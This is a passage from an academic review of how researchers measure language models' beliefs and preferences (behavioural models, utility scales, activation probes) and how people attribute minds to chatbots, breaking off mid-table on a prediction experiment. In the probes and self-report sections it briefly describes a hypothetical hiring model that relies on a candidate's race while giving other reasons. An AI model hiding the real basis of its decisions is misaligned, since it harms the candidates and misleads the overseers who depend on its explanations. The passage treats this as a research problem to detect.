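They call the number $z$. It lies between 0 and 1, and nobody observes it directly. For each yes-or-no prompt $j$, they assume that

$$\text{logit}\,\Pr(a_j = 1 \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j \cdot \text{logit}(z)$$

Here $a_j = 1$ means that the model answers yes, for example to screening. The logit of a probability $p$ is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which maps the range from 0 to 1 onto the whole number line. The parameter $\alpha_j$ measures how readily the model answers yes to that prompt, and $\beta_j$ measures how sharply its answer depends on its belief. Smolin and Wilder require $\beta_j$ to be positive, so that a stronger belief always makes a yes more likely. Without some such restriction, any behaviour would pass the test, because a flexible enough formula can fit any behaviour using a single number for the belief.

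Suppose $\alpha$ is 2.77 and $\beta$ is 2. The model is equally likely to say yes or no when $z$ is 0.2. It says yes 75% of the time when $z$ is 0.3, and 16% of the time when $z$ is 0.1. If $\alpha$ were 13.86 and $\beta$ were 10, the model would act on its belief much more consistently. It would still be equally likely to say yes or no at 0.2, but it would say yes more than 99% of the time at 0.3 and almost never at 0.1.

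Smolin and Wilder assume that when a prompt asks for a probability, the model's answers scatter around $z$. This assumption fixes the scale of $z$, so a $z$ of 0.2 corresponds to a belief the model would report as 20% on average.

Besides kidney disease, the other two domains were the game Werewolf and social science. In Werewolf, players with secret roles try to work out who among them is a werewolf. The model read the transcript of a game from one player's point of view and judged whether a particular other player was a werewolf. In social science, the model read about two conditions of a survey experiment and judged which had produced the higher average result.

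Each domain had 500 cases, with 16 prompts per case. Three prompts asked how likely something was, with the answer given as a number, as one of five ranges, or on a verbal scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other thirteen asked for decisions. One of these simply asked for a choice, and the other twelve also gave a rule for choosing, which was stated in one of three ways. For example, a prompt might tell the model to screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20%. Another might offer a bet that gains four points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise. At a probability of 20%, the bet gains $0.2 \times 4 - 0.8 \times 1 = 0$ points on average, so someone who only cares about the average number of points should accept it above 20% and decline it below. A third might say that missing a sick patient is four times as bad as screening a healthy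 one, which implies the same cut-off.

Smolin and Wilder estimated the $\alpha$s and $\beta$s from most of the cases and used about a fifth for the final test. On those cases they inferred $z$ from the three likelihood answers and predicted the thirteen decisions, then inferred $z$ from the decisions and predicted the likelihood answers. They measured success partly by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5. Predictions for highly capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95 and accounted for about 60% to 90% of the variation in the models' answers. Predictions for weaker models scored much lower. Weaker models also responded differently to rules that should have been equivalent, often needing more confidence to accept a bet than to take the same action under another description. This effect was largely absent in GPT-5.6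 Terra, the strongest of the three models whose cut-offs Smolin and Wilder plotted.

Associations in the training text might explain these results without beliefs. An elderly patient with diabetes could get a high probability and a recommendation for screening because both go with that kind of profile in the text. Smolin and Wilder partly answer this objection. They fitted the link between belief and decision in two domains and used it to predict decisions in the third, including decisions that stated the rule in a way the fit hadn't covered. For the most capable models, the predictions accounted for roughly 60% to 80% of the variation. Facts about diabetes don't help a model identify a werewolf, so what carried over was the way these models turn a likelihood into a decision. Adding a second hidden number didn't improve predictions, though it probably would have if unrelated habits were producing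 the different answers.

For interpretationists, who take a belief to be whatever best predicts behaviour, $z$ is close to an ideal answer key. If a participant says that the model thinks Jamie is probably the werewolf, and $z$ for that game is 0.7, the participant is right. But the method only covers questions with two possible answers, and the models made single decisions rather than long series of them. A user's remark that an assistant "thinks I want a formal tone because I mentioned my boss" has no obvious $z$. In twelve of the thirteen decisions, the model was also given a goal. This is sensible in an experiment about belief, because a choice normally depends on both what an agent believes and what it wants, but the results therefore provide very little evidence about what models want when nobody has given them a goal.

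### Turning choices into a scale

To measure preferences, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, described two outcomes to a model, such as receiving a kayak and a 10% fall in global poverty, and required it to answer "A" or "B" to show which it would prefer. Because the prompt stated the outcomes, the model did not have to work out what its choice would lead to. For most experiments, they asked each question ten times and swapped the order of the options to estimate the probability that the model would choose one outcome over the other.

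They then looked for a scale that fitted these probabilities. Each outcome $x$ gets an average utility $m_x$, meaning how much the model seems to value it, and a variance $v_x$, meaning how much this fluctuates from one occasion to the next. The probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is

$$\Pr(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi(d/s), \qquad d = m_x - m_y, \qquad s = \sqrt{v_x + v_y}$$

The function $\Phi$ converts the scaled difference $d/s$ into a probability using the normal (bell-shaped) curve. When the two averages are equal, $d/s$ is 0 and the probability is 50%.

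Suppose a model chooses $10,000 over a car 84% of the time, and the car over $1,000 also 84% of the time. If every variance is 0.5, $s$ is 1, and these choices fit utilities of 2 for the $10,000, 1 for the car and 0 for the $1,000. The model should then choose $10,000 over $1,000 about 98% of the time, a comparison that wasn't used to estimate the utilities. If it usually chose the $1,000 instead, its preferences would form a cycle, and no scale could fit all three comparisons.

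Mazeika and colleagues had 23 models choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, and fitted a utility scale to each model's choices. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples were cyclic, meaning that the model preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. The scale also predicted choices left out of the fit more accurately in larger models, and it partly predicted answers to open-ended questions. Asked questions such as which painting they would save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

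The finding that attracted most attention concerned the value of lives. To compare quantities, Mazeika and colleagues fitted curves of the form

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

where $N$ is the number of lives saved in country $X$. They then asked how many lives in one country had the same utility as a single life in another, and concluded that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

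A ratio like this can suggest a stronger preference than the model has. If $a$ is the same for both countries, the ratio is 10 when the two values of $b$ differ by $a \ln 10$, or about $2.3a$. In a model that barely responded to the number of lives, with an $a$ of 0.1, that difference would be only 0.23. With variances of 0.5, the model would choose one Japanese life over one American life 59% of the time, which most people would call a slight preference. These are not GPT-4o's fitted values, but they show why an exchange rate is hard to interpret without knowing $a$.

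### When the question makes the preference

A model's choice can depend on the order of the options. When Mazeika and colleagues offered GPT-4o $3,000 or a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. But in both orders, it chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. They concluded that the model uses "always pick A" to express indifference when the prompt has no option for it. In support, they showed that averaging over the two orders made the fitted scale predict other choices much better.

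The averaging result is weaker evidence for this than they suggest. Averaging would also improve the fit if the model merely defaulted to the first option whenever its preference was weak. But under either explanation, anyone who says that GPT-4o prefers the car to $3,000, or $3,000 to the car, should be scored as wrong.

Later work supports the link between position and weak preference. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) showed models every pair of options in both orders and counted how often they picked the same position twice. This never happened in the 1,260 comparisons where one option was plainly better. It happened in 14% of comparisons that involved a trade-off, and in 42% of those where the two options were equally good by an objective measure. In some models, however, position alone decides the choice. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*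 (2026) tried to estimate from models' choices how much they would pay for particular features, but Llama 3.2 3B always took the first option, so its choices revealed nothing about its preferences. GPT-4o showed little or no order bias there, presumably because fewer of its comparisons were close.

Mazeika and colleagues also checked whether their results depended on wording. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the request, changed the option labels, and placed the question inside a long software log. GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini ranked the outcomes in much the same way each time. This is good evidence that the rankings don't depend on one prompt, but every check still required the models to choose one of the options.

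In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives from eleven countries on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, and it favoured some countries over others. When they added a fifth, neutral point, it chose "no preference" for every pair of countries. They conclude that the ranking came largely from the method. They measured an average rating rather than an exchange rate, so they didn't repeat the original analysis exactly, but the change in the answers is hard to dismiss.

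The neutral answers are harder to interpret. GPT-4o might be indifferent, or it might have learned that "no preference" is the proper thing to say about human lives and still favour one side if forced to choose. A possible test is to make one side slightly better, such as saving eleven people instead of ten. An agent that values all lives equally should prefer saving the eleven, wherever they live. If the model still chose "no preference", its neutral answers would look more like a refusal to compare. If it favoured the eleven in every pairing, the indifference would look real.

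### Stated and revealed preferences

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which researchers infer from what people choose. Several recent studies look for a gap between the two in language models. *Alignment Revisited* (2025), for example, covers preferences about risk, fairness and reciprocity, and varies the wording of the choices. The apparent size of the gap depends heavily on which answers the researchers allow.

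Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, compared the stated and revealed preferences of 24 models across 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity. For stated preferences, they asked each model which of two values mattered more. For revealed preferences, they used 3,000 dilemmas in which each of two actions served different values, and ranked the values by how often the model's choices favoured them. They calculated the correlation between the stated and revealed rankings, which is 1 if the rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

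When models had to pick a side in both the abstract questions and the dilemmas, the correlation varied widely between models. Mahajan and colleagues then allowed "equal preference" and "depends" as answers to the abstract questions, and ranked the values using only the non-neutral answers. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. Apparently, many of the forced answers had been close to arbitrary and had obscured priorities that the model did act on. But when the dilemmas allowed neutral answers too, the correlation for many models fell to around zero or below. Many models now chose a neutral answer most of the time, so the rankings depended on only a few choices.

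The same model can therefore look consistent or inconsistent, depending on the answer format. The most useful result for an answer key is the rise to 0.7, because it suggests that a model's abstract answers predict its choices when those answers aren't neutral. To get that result, Mahajan and colleagues had to discard the neutral answers, which models gave to between 48% and 100% of the abstract questions. Even the "revealed" preferences came from stories about what an AI should do, so they don't show how a model would behave if it were actually in charge of someone's files.

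A model's preferences can also change with the role it is playing. When *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* had Gemini 3.1 Pro play a student who wanted the cheapest option, price alone predicted every choice. Somebody who concluded that the system "wants to save money" would have correctly described the student but learned little about the assistant.

### Reading beliefs from activations

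Probes like those that read the Othello board can also look for beliefs. To build one, researchers give a network thousands of statements, record the activations that each statement produces, and label each statement as true or false. The simplest probes then look for a direction $\theta$ in the space of activations that separates the two groups. A new statement with activations $h$ gets the score

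$$g(h) = h \cdot \theta + c$$

where $c$ is a constant, and the probe classifies the statement as true if the score is high enough. The probe never sees the statement itself, so it has to rely on information in the network.

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell reported that probes of this general kind were highly accurate. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann then tested them on sentences containing "not". Accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after the probes had been trained on other negated sentences (recounted in Herrmann and Levinstein, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, 2024).

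Suppose a probe has learned to detect whether two things usually go together, not whether a sentence is true. It will correctly label "Paris is the capital of France" true and "Penguins can fly" false. But it will also label "Paris is not the capital of France" true and "Penguins cannot fly" false, so on an equal mixture of plain and negated sentences it will be right half the time. Someone who tested it only on plain sentences would see high accuracy and could wrongly conclude that it detects truth.

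Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for deciding whether an internal state is enough like a belief to deserve the name:

- Accuracy: on settled questions that the model ought to know about, the state should mostly match the truth. Otherwise it can't help to explain why the model does so well.
- Coherence: the reading should stay the same when a sentence is reworded without changing its meaning, and should roughly obey logic and probability. A model that strongly believes Paris is in France should strongly disbelieve that Paris is not in France.
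- Uniformity: researchers should be able to read the state in the same way whether the subject is cities, numbers or job applicants.
- Use: the model should rely on the state when it produces text. For example, researchers might alter the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" to make the sentence register as false. If the model then recommends taking a newspaper out in the rain, it was probably using that state.

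All four standards come in degrees, and none is enough alone. A probe that detects what is widely believed, as Friedman and Duede worried one might, could still meet the first two. Uniformity is the most debatable standard. Herrmann and Levinstein say they include it partly for convenience, because researchers couldn't use a state they had to find again for every topic. A model might have beliefs about both cities and medicines even if it stored them in different ways.

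They favoured looking inside models partly because they thought behaviour offered too little evidence. Economists can pay people to bet according to their beliefs, but a model can't receive the money and may not care about it. Smolin and Wilder's results weaken this argument because the strongest models, without payment, accepted and declined imaginary bets much as their other answers implied they should.

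Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, identify another reason why probes fail. Most can only classify a statement as true or false, but the model may have no belief about it. To test this, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad wrote statements about cities, medicines and word meanings, including some about things that don't exist, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". They tested 16 openly available models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. Common probes often confidently classified the statements about invented things as true or false, and did worse on topics they hadn't been trained on.

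Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's own probe has a third category for statements that the model treats as neither true nor false, and it looks at every word of a sentence instead of only the last. It performed better and transferred better between topics. The directions for "true" and "false" inside these networks were not exactly opposite, so the networks don't represent falsehood as just the opposite of truth. When Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad pushed a network's activations along the "true" direction, the probability of the correct next words changed more than that of random words, so the network was probably using this information. Together, these results count towards the standards of accuracy and use, and to some extent uniformity. However, the tests covered only simple English statements and no very large models.

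To check people's attributions against a probe, the probe has to detect what the model believes, including where the model is wrong. But researchers train probes on labels that record what is true, and better classifiers won't necessarily solve this problem. Suppose a model has learned from a bad source that Bissau is in Congo. If a probe classifies that statement as true, it might have made a mistake, or it might have correctly detected the model's false belief. Accuracy tests can't distinguish these cases. People's attributions most need checking where the model's beliefs are false, because a user who assumes that the model believes whatever is true will be right about everything else.

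Probes can also measure preferences to some extent. Mazeika and colleagues trained them to predict an outcome's utility from the activations it produced, and in larger models these predictions came close to the accuracy of the fitted scale. The activations therefore contain information about the model's choices before it makes them. But the probes were still judged against the same forced choices, so such a probe reproduces any distortion that the forced choice created.

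### Asking the model

When studying people, researchers usually resort to asking them what they believe or want. Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that asking also works quite well for some of a model's beliefs. In the best models, a single reported probability achieved over 90% of the above-chance predictive success of all the other answers combined. For example, if the other answers together achieved a concordance of 0.90, where chance is 0.50, the single report would achieve at least 0.86. In weaker models, a report was a much poorer predictor.

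This success doesn't require introspection, which is an agent's awareness of its own mental states. The question is how likely the patient is to have kidney disease, so the model only has to think about the patient. Similarly, someone who is asked whether it will rain can answer by looking at the sky, and we still learn what they believe. Introspection becomes necessary when the question is about the model itself, such as what it wants or why it chose something, and the evidence on those questions is less encouraging.

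Mazeika and colleagues note that GPT-4o may deny preferring one country's people to another's, even though its forced choices rank them. Given Khan and colleagues' experiment, the denial is not obviously wrong. But it would be poor evidence either way, because a model can learn to say that all lives are equal regardless of how it chooses. Mahajan and colleagues also gave each model its own stated ranking of values as an instruction before presenting the dilemmas. This rarely brought the models' choices closer to their rankings, and for the Claude models it made the match worse.

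Human self-reports fail in a similar way, as Johansson's experiment with swapped photographs showed. The experimenters could tell that people's explanations were confabulated because they knew which face each person had picked. Swapping the order of options lets us check a model's explanations in a similar way. Suppose that GPT-4o chose the $3,000 when it came first and explained that cash is flexible, then chose the car when the car came first and explained that a car is useful every day. Both explanations would leave out the order, which made the difference. Mazeika and colleagues allowed only a letter as an answer, so their experiment doesn't show how GPT-4o would have explained its choices.

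Unlike the explanations that Johansson collected, reasoning texts come before the model's answer and can affect it. Smolin and Wilder measured this effect in Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. For each of 30 cases per domain, they had the model write five separate reasoning texts, then drew five probability answers from each text. About half of the variation in answers to the same case depended on which reasoning text preceded them. Khan and colleagues had models compare job applicants' cover letters that expressed different cultural values, and found that asking for reasons before the rating significantly changed the ratings on three of the six values.

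A reasoning text often helps to produce the answer, but it might leave out something else that did. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of a model that interviews job candidates, relies on a candidate's race, and justifies its recommendation on other grounds. They cite 2023 work by Joyce Zhou and Thorsten Joachims showing how easy it is to write justifications that don't reflect how a model reached its decision. Reading one text can't reveal such an omission, but an experimenter could change only the candidate's race and run the interview again. If the recommendation changed and neither reasoning text mentioned race, the texts would have left out a cause.

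If a participant reads a conversation and says what the model believed by the end of it, the experimenter should build the answer key by appending the test questions to copies of that conversation, including its reasoning text. In a new run, the model might reason its way to a different belief.

### Which answer key to use

For beliefs about yes-or-no matters of fact, the best standard for scoring people's attributions is currently the model's behaviour across several kinds of question. With a very capable model, an experimenter can probably save effort by asking for a probability in copies of the conversation and checking it against a few of the model's decisions. A weak model may not have a belief stable enough to score precise attributions against. Probes are more useful as a second check, particularly where a model might have a reason to speak and act in ways that don't match what it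 represents as true.

The sixteen prompts and a probe can disagree when a model plays a character such as Aristotle. The prompts would then measure the character's belief, while the probe might detect what the network represents as true. The right answer key therefore depends on whether the question is about the character or the network.

Desires are harder to measure than beliefs, because training can too easily shape a model's self-reports, and probes for utility depend on the choices they were trained to predict. The remaining evidence is the model's choices, but only those that stay the same when the experimenter changes the order of the options, changes the wording or offers a neutral answer. GPT-4o still preferred $10,000 to a car when the order changed, but its ranking of countries didn't hold when it could give a neutral answer. Experimenters can still use the country comparisons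 to test whether people can predict forced choices, but they shouldn't describe the results as showing whether people know what the model wants.

Keeping unstable items in the answer key would also understate people's accuracy. Suppose an experiment uses 100 close comparisons, and position alone decides 42 of them, as in the study of economic preferences. Participants don't know which option the model saw first. Someone who knew all the model's real preferences would get the other 58 right and guess about half of the 42 correctly, for a score of about 79%. The missing 21 points would look like errors about the model's desires, even though the model had no stable preference on those items. It would be fairer to let participants answer "no stable preference" and count that as correct for those 42.

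## Surveys of what people attribute to chatbots

Measuring how accurately people attribute beliefs to a model requires a record of what they think it believes, as well as an answer key for its actual beliefs. Surveys are the biggest source of evidence about what people think, but almost all of them cover only capacities. Participants rate how capable ChatGPT is of knowing or planning things, without having to say what it knows or is planning. The results mostly show how willing people are to attribute mental states to a chatbot, and very little about which beliefs and desires they attribute.

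### How much mind people see in ChatGPT

In July 2023, Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked 300 people in the United States whether ChatGPT has conscious experiences. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (it clearly doesn't) to 100 (it clearly does). A third of them chose 1, and the average was about 26. More frequent users of such systems tended to give higher ratings. In the University of Waterloo's press release, *Is AI conscious?*, Colombatto says that for most of the public AI consciousness is "already a reality". Live Science made a similar claim in its headline, *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'*.

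These summaries count everyone who chose 2 or more as a yes. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, put the same question to 410 Americans in the summer of 2024. 43% chose 1, and the median answer was 6. Someone who chooses 6 out of 100 may be almost sure that ChatGPT isn't conscious, but unwilling to rule it out.

The same participants rated how capable ChatGPT is of 20 mental states, again from 1 to 100. The ten states related to intelligence, such as memory, planning and reasoning, averaged 59, while the ten related to experience, such as happiness, fear and guilt, averaged 12. People who used social AI apps such as Replika gave higher ratings of consciousness, but use of ordinary chatbots had no clear association with these ratings once the analysis accounted for use of those apps. Using the apps may lead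 people to believe they are talking to a conscious being, or people already inclined to believe this may be drawn to the apps. A single survey can't distinguish these explanations.

Stone (2025), in *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, had 529 people rate ChatGPT alongside more familiar targets. They rated it above infants, animals and robots for thinking, though not above adults. For experience, meaning the capacity to feel, they rated it below everything except robots. So people attribute to ChatGPT a combination of thought and feeling that no familiar creature has, rather than simply treating it as a person.

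The pattern may differ outside the United States, where most of this research took place. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, describe a study of how East Asian and Western participants saw robots. Among East Asians, a belief that objects can have a spirit was associated with attributing more thought to robots, but not more emotion. Among Westerners, the same belief was associated with attributing more emotion, but not more thought.

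### Knowledge, belief and desire

Colombatto and Fleming's list of 20 states contains neither belief nor desire, though "knowing" and "hope" come close. Chen, Kim and colleagues used a longer list that has both in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (2026). In November 2024 they asked 470 American adults with no expertise in computing to rate how capable language models are of 40 things, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (highly). An earlier paper on the same experiment, Chen, Kim and colleagues' *Portraying Large Language Models as Machines, Tools, or Companions*, sorts the items into three groups adapted from previous research and ranks them within each group. The ranks below come from the 118 participants who saw no video beforehand.

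| State | Item | Rank within its group |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Knowing things | 3rd of 13 items, mostly about perception and thought |
| Belief | Holding beliefs | 7th of 12 items, mostly about emotion and social or moral life, just below being self-aware |
| Intention | Having intentions | 1st of 15 items, mostly about bodily feelings and acting on one's own initiative |
| Desire | Having desires | 8th of the same 15 items, just below experiencing joy |

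Coming first in the last group isn't much of an achievement, since that group averaged only 1.7 out of 7 across the whole experiment.

In the later paper, Chen and colleagues derived the groups from participants' ratings using factor analysis, which puts items together when people who rate one of them highly also tend to rate the others highly. "Knowing things" fell into a cognitive group that averaged 4.6. "Holding beliefs" and "having intentions" fell into a group they call emotional, which averaged 1.75. This grouping means that participants who rated a model's emotions highly tended to rate its beliefs highly too, not that they think a belief is a feeling. In a follow-up with 604 new participants in August 2025, five items from the emotional group (thoughts, intentions, beliefs, free will and self-awareness) averaged about 2.2, while five cognitive items, including knowledge, averaged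 about 5.2.

Participants appear to say that models know a great deal but believe almost nothing. This is strange because most philosophers think that knowing something requires believing it.

The wording probably explains some of this. People readily say that a satnav knows the way, and may mean only that it contains the information, but "holding beliefs" sounds like having religious or political convictions. Someone who gives that item a 1 might still say that an assistant thinks the meeting is on Tuesday. The low ratings are therefore weak evidence that people refuse to attribute ordinary beliefs to chatbots. To find out whether they do, researchers would have to ask about a particular belief in a particular conversation. "Having desires" has a similar problem, since it suggests longing or appetite more than wanting to finish a task.

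### What a five-minute video changes

Chen and colleagues tested whether these ratings depend on how other people describe the technology. They made three videos, each under five minutes long, with the same narrator, similar graphics and the same explanation of how models learn from data. The videos differed in one section. The first presented language models as machines that predict the next word, and the second as tools, with advice on how to use them. The third presented them as companions and compared talking to one with talking to "a close friend who truly cares about you". Participants watched one video or none, then rated the 40 capacities.

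Only the companion video changed the ratings. Participants who watched it gave an average rating of 2.76, compared with 2.40 for everyone else. Ratings rose from 4.47 to 5.00 for cognitive items and from 1.62 to 2.15 for emotional items, but stayed close to 1 for physiological items, such as getting hungry. The difference remained when Chen and colleagues removed the five capacities the video mentioned, so participants were not just repeating what they had heard, though they may still have been trying to give the answers the video seemed to call for. The effect appeared again in the 2025 follow-up.

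Stone tried something similar, having participants read a news story that described the technology in either human or computational terms, but the wording didn't affect their ratings. The sample seems to have been large enough to detect an effect like the one Chen and colleagues found. Their figures imply that participants' average ratings had a standard deviation of about 0.8, so the companion video's effect was a little over 0.4 standard deviations. If Stone divided 529 people evenly between two stories, an effect of that size would almost certainly have shown up. The more likely explanation is that a metaphor in a news story influences people much less than several minutes of being told that a chatbot is a social agent. The machine video didn't lower ratings either, so there is so far no sign that describing chatbots mechanically makes people attribute less to them.

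The follow-up also tested behaviour by having participants answer eight obscure factual questions with help from an invented system called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half (not the same half) contradicted themselves. Participants gave the same answer as Theta about 75% of the time, whichever video they had seen, even though the companion video had raised their opinion of what language models can do.

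The machine video had the opposite pattern of effects. It did not change the ratings, but participants who saw it agreed with 57% of Theta's self-contradictory answers, compared with 62% for all participants. What people attribute to a model is apparently a poor predictor of how they will use it, at least for questions like these.

Using Theta may also have changed what people thought. Some participants rated the capacities before the questions and some afterwards. In the companion group, those who had already used Theta rated the cognitive items 5.41 on average, compared with 5.83 for those who hadn't. That difference is nearly as large as the rise the companion video produced in the first experiment, but it comes from an exploratory comparison that was only just statistically significant.

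Cognitive ratings were also lower overall in August 2025 than in November 2024, although language models had become more capable. People may have learned more about the models' weaknesses. But Chen and colleagues screened the first sample by knowledge of AI and the second by how often people used language models, so the change may not reflect a shift in public opinion.

### Attributed intelligence and taking advice

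Colombatto and colleagues found a closer link between attributions and behaviour. Their participants guessed which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, saw an answer that supposedly came from ChatGPT, and could then change their own. The advice differed from their answer on 39% of the questions, and they switched on 58% of those. People who rated ChatGPT's intelligence higher switched more often. Those who rated its capacity for experience higher switched slightly less often, and those who rated its consciousness higher did not switch more often.

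The advice actually came from people who had done the task earlier. It was right 62% of the time, about as often as the participants themselves, so following it didn't change their accuracy. Participants who trusted ChatGPT's intelligence may still have been right about it, since ChatGPT would presumably have known the populations much better than an earlier participant. What people said about its intelligence was correlated with what they did, but we can't tell whether the high opinion caused the switching. Both could come from a general enthusiasm for technology.

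Participants who rated ChatGPT as more conscious also said they trusted its advice more in general (a correlation of 0.25), but they were no more likely to take it.

### People who confide in chatbots

*The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) reports a larger and more recent survey of people who might be expected to attribute the most to chatbots. Researchers at Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center surveyed 1,000 American users in May 2026. Of these, 43% agreed that AI "understands me as a person", 39% that it understands them better than most people do, and 36% that it cares about their well-being.

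These figures cover only companion users, who made up 27% of the roughly 4,000 internet-using adults that Rainie and Husser (2026) screened. The 43% who feel understood are therefore about 12% of online adults (0.43 × 0.27 = 0.12). The definition of "companion user" was also broad, since using a chatbot to amuse oneself was enough to qualify, and this was the most common qualifying use.

Of these users, 27% said that their chatbot at times wants to keep them talking, which comes close to attributing a particular desire to it. A company might have designed the product to prolong conversations without the model having any such goal, so a user who notices the effect could be wrong to attribute the desire to the chatbot rather than the company. The questionnaire also appears to have asked whether AI ever *seems* to want to keep users talking, and someone could say yes without thinking that it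 wants anything.

Some survey questions are too broad to measure how common an attribution is. In Verasight's *Seven in ten say animals, nature, or robots can experience feelings* (2026), 68% of Americans agreed that non-human entities experience feelings, with animals, nature and robots given as examples. Someone who attributes feelings only to animals could agree with that statement.

### Scoring the public against the experts

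In the Waterloo press release, Colombatto contrasts public and expert opinion on chatbot consciousness. The gap is some evidence that the public is wrong, but some experts regard the question as open, and a participant who answers 6 out of 100 may not disagree with them. According to Live Science, non-experts may also understand "phenomenal consciousness" differently from psychologists or neuroscientists, in which case the two groups have answered different questions.

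For belief and desire, the dispute between representationalists and interpretationists means that there isn't even a settled expert opinion to compare with.

People's ratings of chatbots may partly measure writing style. *AI models as consciousness attributors* describes an earlier survey in which chatbots' expressions of emotion and reflections on their own thinking did more to make them seem conscious than apparent knowledge did. Developers can train a model to produce more or less of this kind of language. The same cue also sometimes raised one person's rating and lowered another's. Freire and colleagues call the general tendency to see a mind in such language "linguistic pareidolia", after the habit of seeing faces in clouds. They point out that this doesn't make every psychological attribution to a machine mistaken. But we can't infer much about whether an attribution is correct from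 how natural it feels.

### Whether people mean it

All of this assumes that people who say a chatbot knows or cares believe what they say. In *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, Uwe Peters distinguishes ten attitudes, from deliberate pretence to delusion, that could lead people to say the same thing. Some survey respondents might give the answer they think is expected. Others might be showing loyalty to a group, such as a forum of Replika fans, much as some American conservatives who called Obama the "antichrist" seem to have been expressing support for their side. Some people might play along because it makes the conversation more enjoyable. As a precaution, others might accept that a chatbot is conscious and treat it accordingly, without judging that it is.

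Peters notes that Replika's owners advertise it as an "empathetic friend" but say on a help page that it isn't sentient. A user who repeats that description in a survey may believe it or may only have picked up the usual way of talking about the product.

Clark and Fischer proposed in 2023 that people treat social robots as depictions of agents, roughly as an audience treats puppets. If people treat chatbots the same way, as fictionalists about chatbots would expect, a survey item such as "AI cares about my well-being" is ambiguous, because a person might be answering about the character or about the machine. One Elon respondent wrote that AI doesn't care about them but is good at making them feel as though it does, a distinction the item doesn't draw. The ambiguity could explain some of the disagreement between respondents, but it is hard to apply to everyone. Another respondent wrote that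 it is best to stay on AI's good side and be kind to it because of what it might be able to do in future, a precaution that would make little sense if they saw AI as only a depiction.

People's own words can also give a different impression from their ratings. When the Elon researchers invited the same users to describe their relationship with AI, the most common theme was that it is just a tool. But the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *From the 2026 survey* (2026) also quotes one person who trusted it because "he's completely aware of who I am". Answering was optional, so we can't estimate from these comments what share of users hold either view.

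The opposite mismatch also occurs. *The Embodied Hijack* cites a systematic review which found that users consistently attribute beliefs, intentions and goals to artificial agents even though they acknowledge that the agents don't have them. Language makes this hard to avoid. As Freire and colleagues observe, even "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" gives ChatGPT the grammatical role of a speaker. Someone who says after a failed deletion that the assistant "thinks" the file is gone may have no better way to put it, and may still give "holding beliefs" a 1 in a survey.

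Peters suggests looking at how people use an attribution, such as whether they rely on it in their reasoning and planning, and whether they give it up when they meet evidence against it. Someone might feel guilty after insulting a chatbot while sincerely denying that it can be hurt. Researchers could use reaction times or other indirect measures to look for such conflicts, but studies of AI consciousness have so far relied on self-reports. A simpler approach for beliefs and desires is to ask the person what the chatbot will do next.

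## Experiments on predicting what a model will choose

Someone who thinks an assistant wants to save its user money should expect it to book the cheaper of two similar flights. If it books the more expensive one, that counts against the attribution. Predicting choices is therefore the closest researchers have to a test of attributed desires, as long as the chooser knows what each option leads to and neither option is simply the correct answer. Otherwise, a surprising choice could come from ignorance or a mistake. Economists already have problems that largely meet these conditions, such as deciding how much money to share with a stranger.

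A correct prediction can rest on a wrong attribution. If a model gives a stranger 50 of its user's 100 tokens, someone who thinks it wants equal shares gets the same score as someone who expects software to pick the middle of any range. A person can also be right about what a model cares about but get no credit because they misjudge how much it cares.

### Ten problems and a chatbot

The most complete experiment of this kind is in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026), which first appeared in 2025. In January 2025, they recruited 300 people living in the United States through the online platform Prolific. Participants first earned tokens by making their own choices in nine problems about risk, waiting, generosity and strategy. They then predicted an AI chatbot's average choice on behalf of a human user in each of the same nine problems and one new one.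 Each prediction within 10% of the chatbot's average earned 100 tokens, worth ten cents.

He and colleagues showed participants the chatbot's instructions, which described it as "a powerful decision-making agent and a helpful assistant" that strictly follows the user's instructions. According to the instructions, the user was busy, needed an answer in exactly the requested format, and might receive tokens depending on that answer. Participants didn't learn that the chatbot was GPT-4o.

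GPT-4o answered without first writing any reasoning. He and colleagues averaged its 20 most likely answers, weighting each by the probability the model gave it, so the criterion was close to the model's exact average under those instructions.

| Problem | People chose | People predicted | GPT-4o chose | Relative prediction accuracy | Self-projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stake up to 100 tokens on a 35% chance of tripling them | 32.0 | 36.5 | 11.8 | 0.15 | 0.37 |
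| Stake up to 200 tokens on a 50% chance of getting 2.5 times as many | 91.8 | 96.8 | 123.1 | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| Smallest payment in 60 days worth taking over 150 tokens in 30 days | 300.5 | 282.3 | 174.9 | 0.15 | 0.46 |
| Give a stranger some of 100 tokens | 27.3 | 31.7 | 48.9 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Give a stranger some of 300 tokens | 80.4 | 90.4 | 142.6 | 0.16 | 0.44 |
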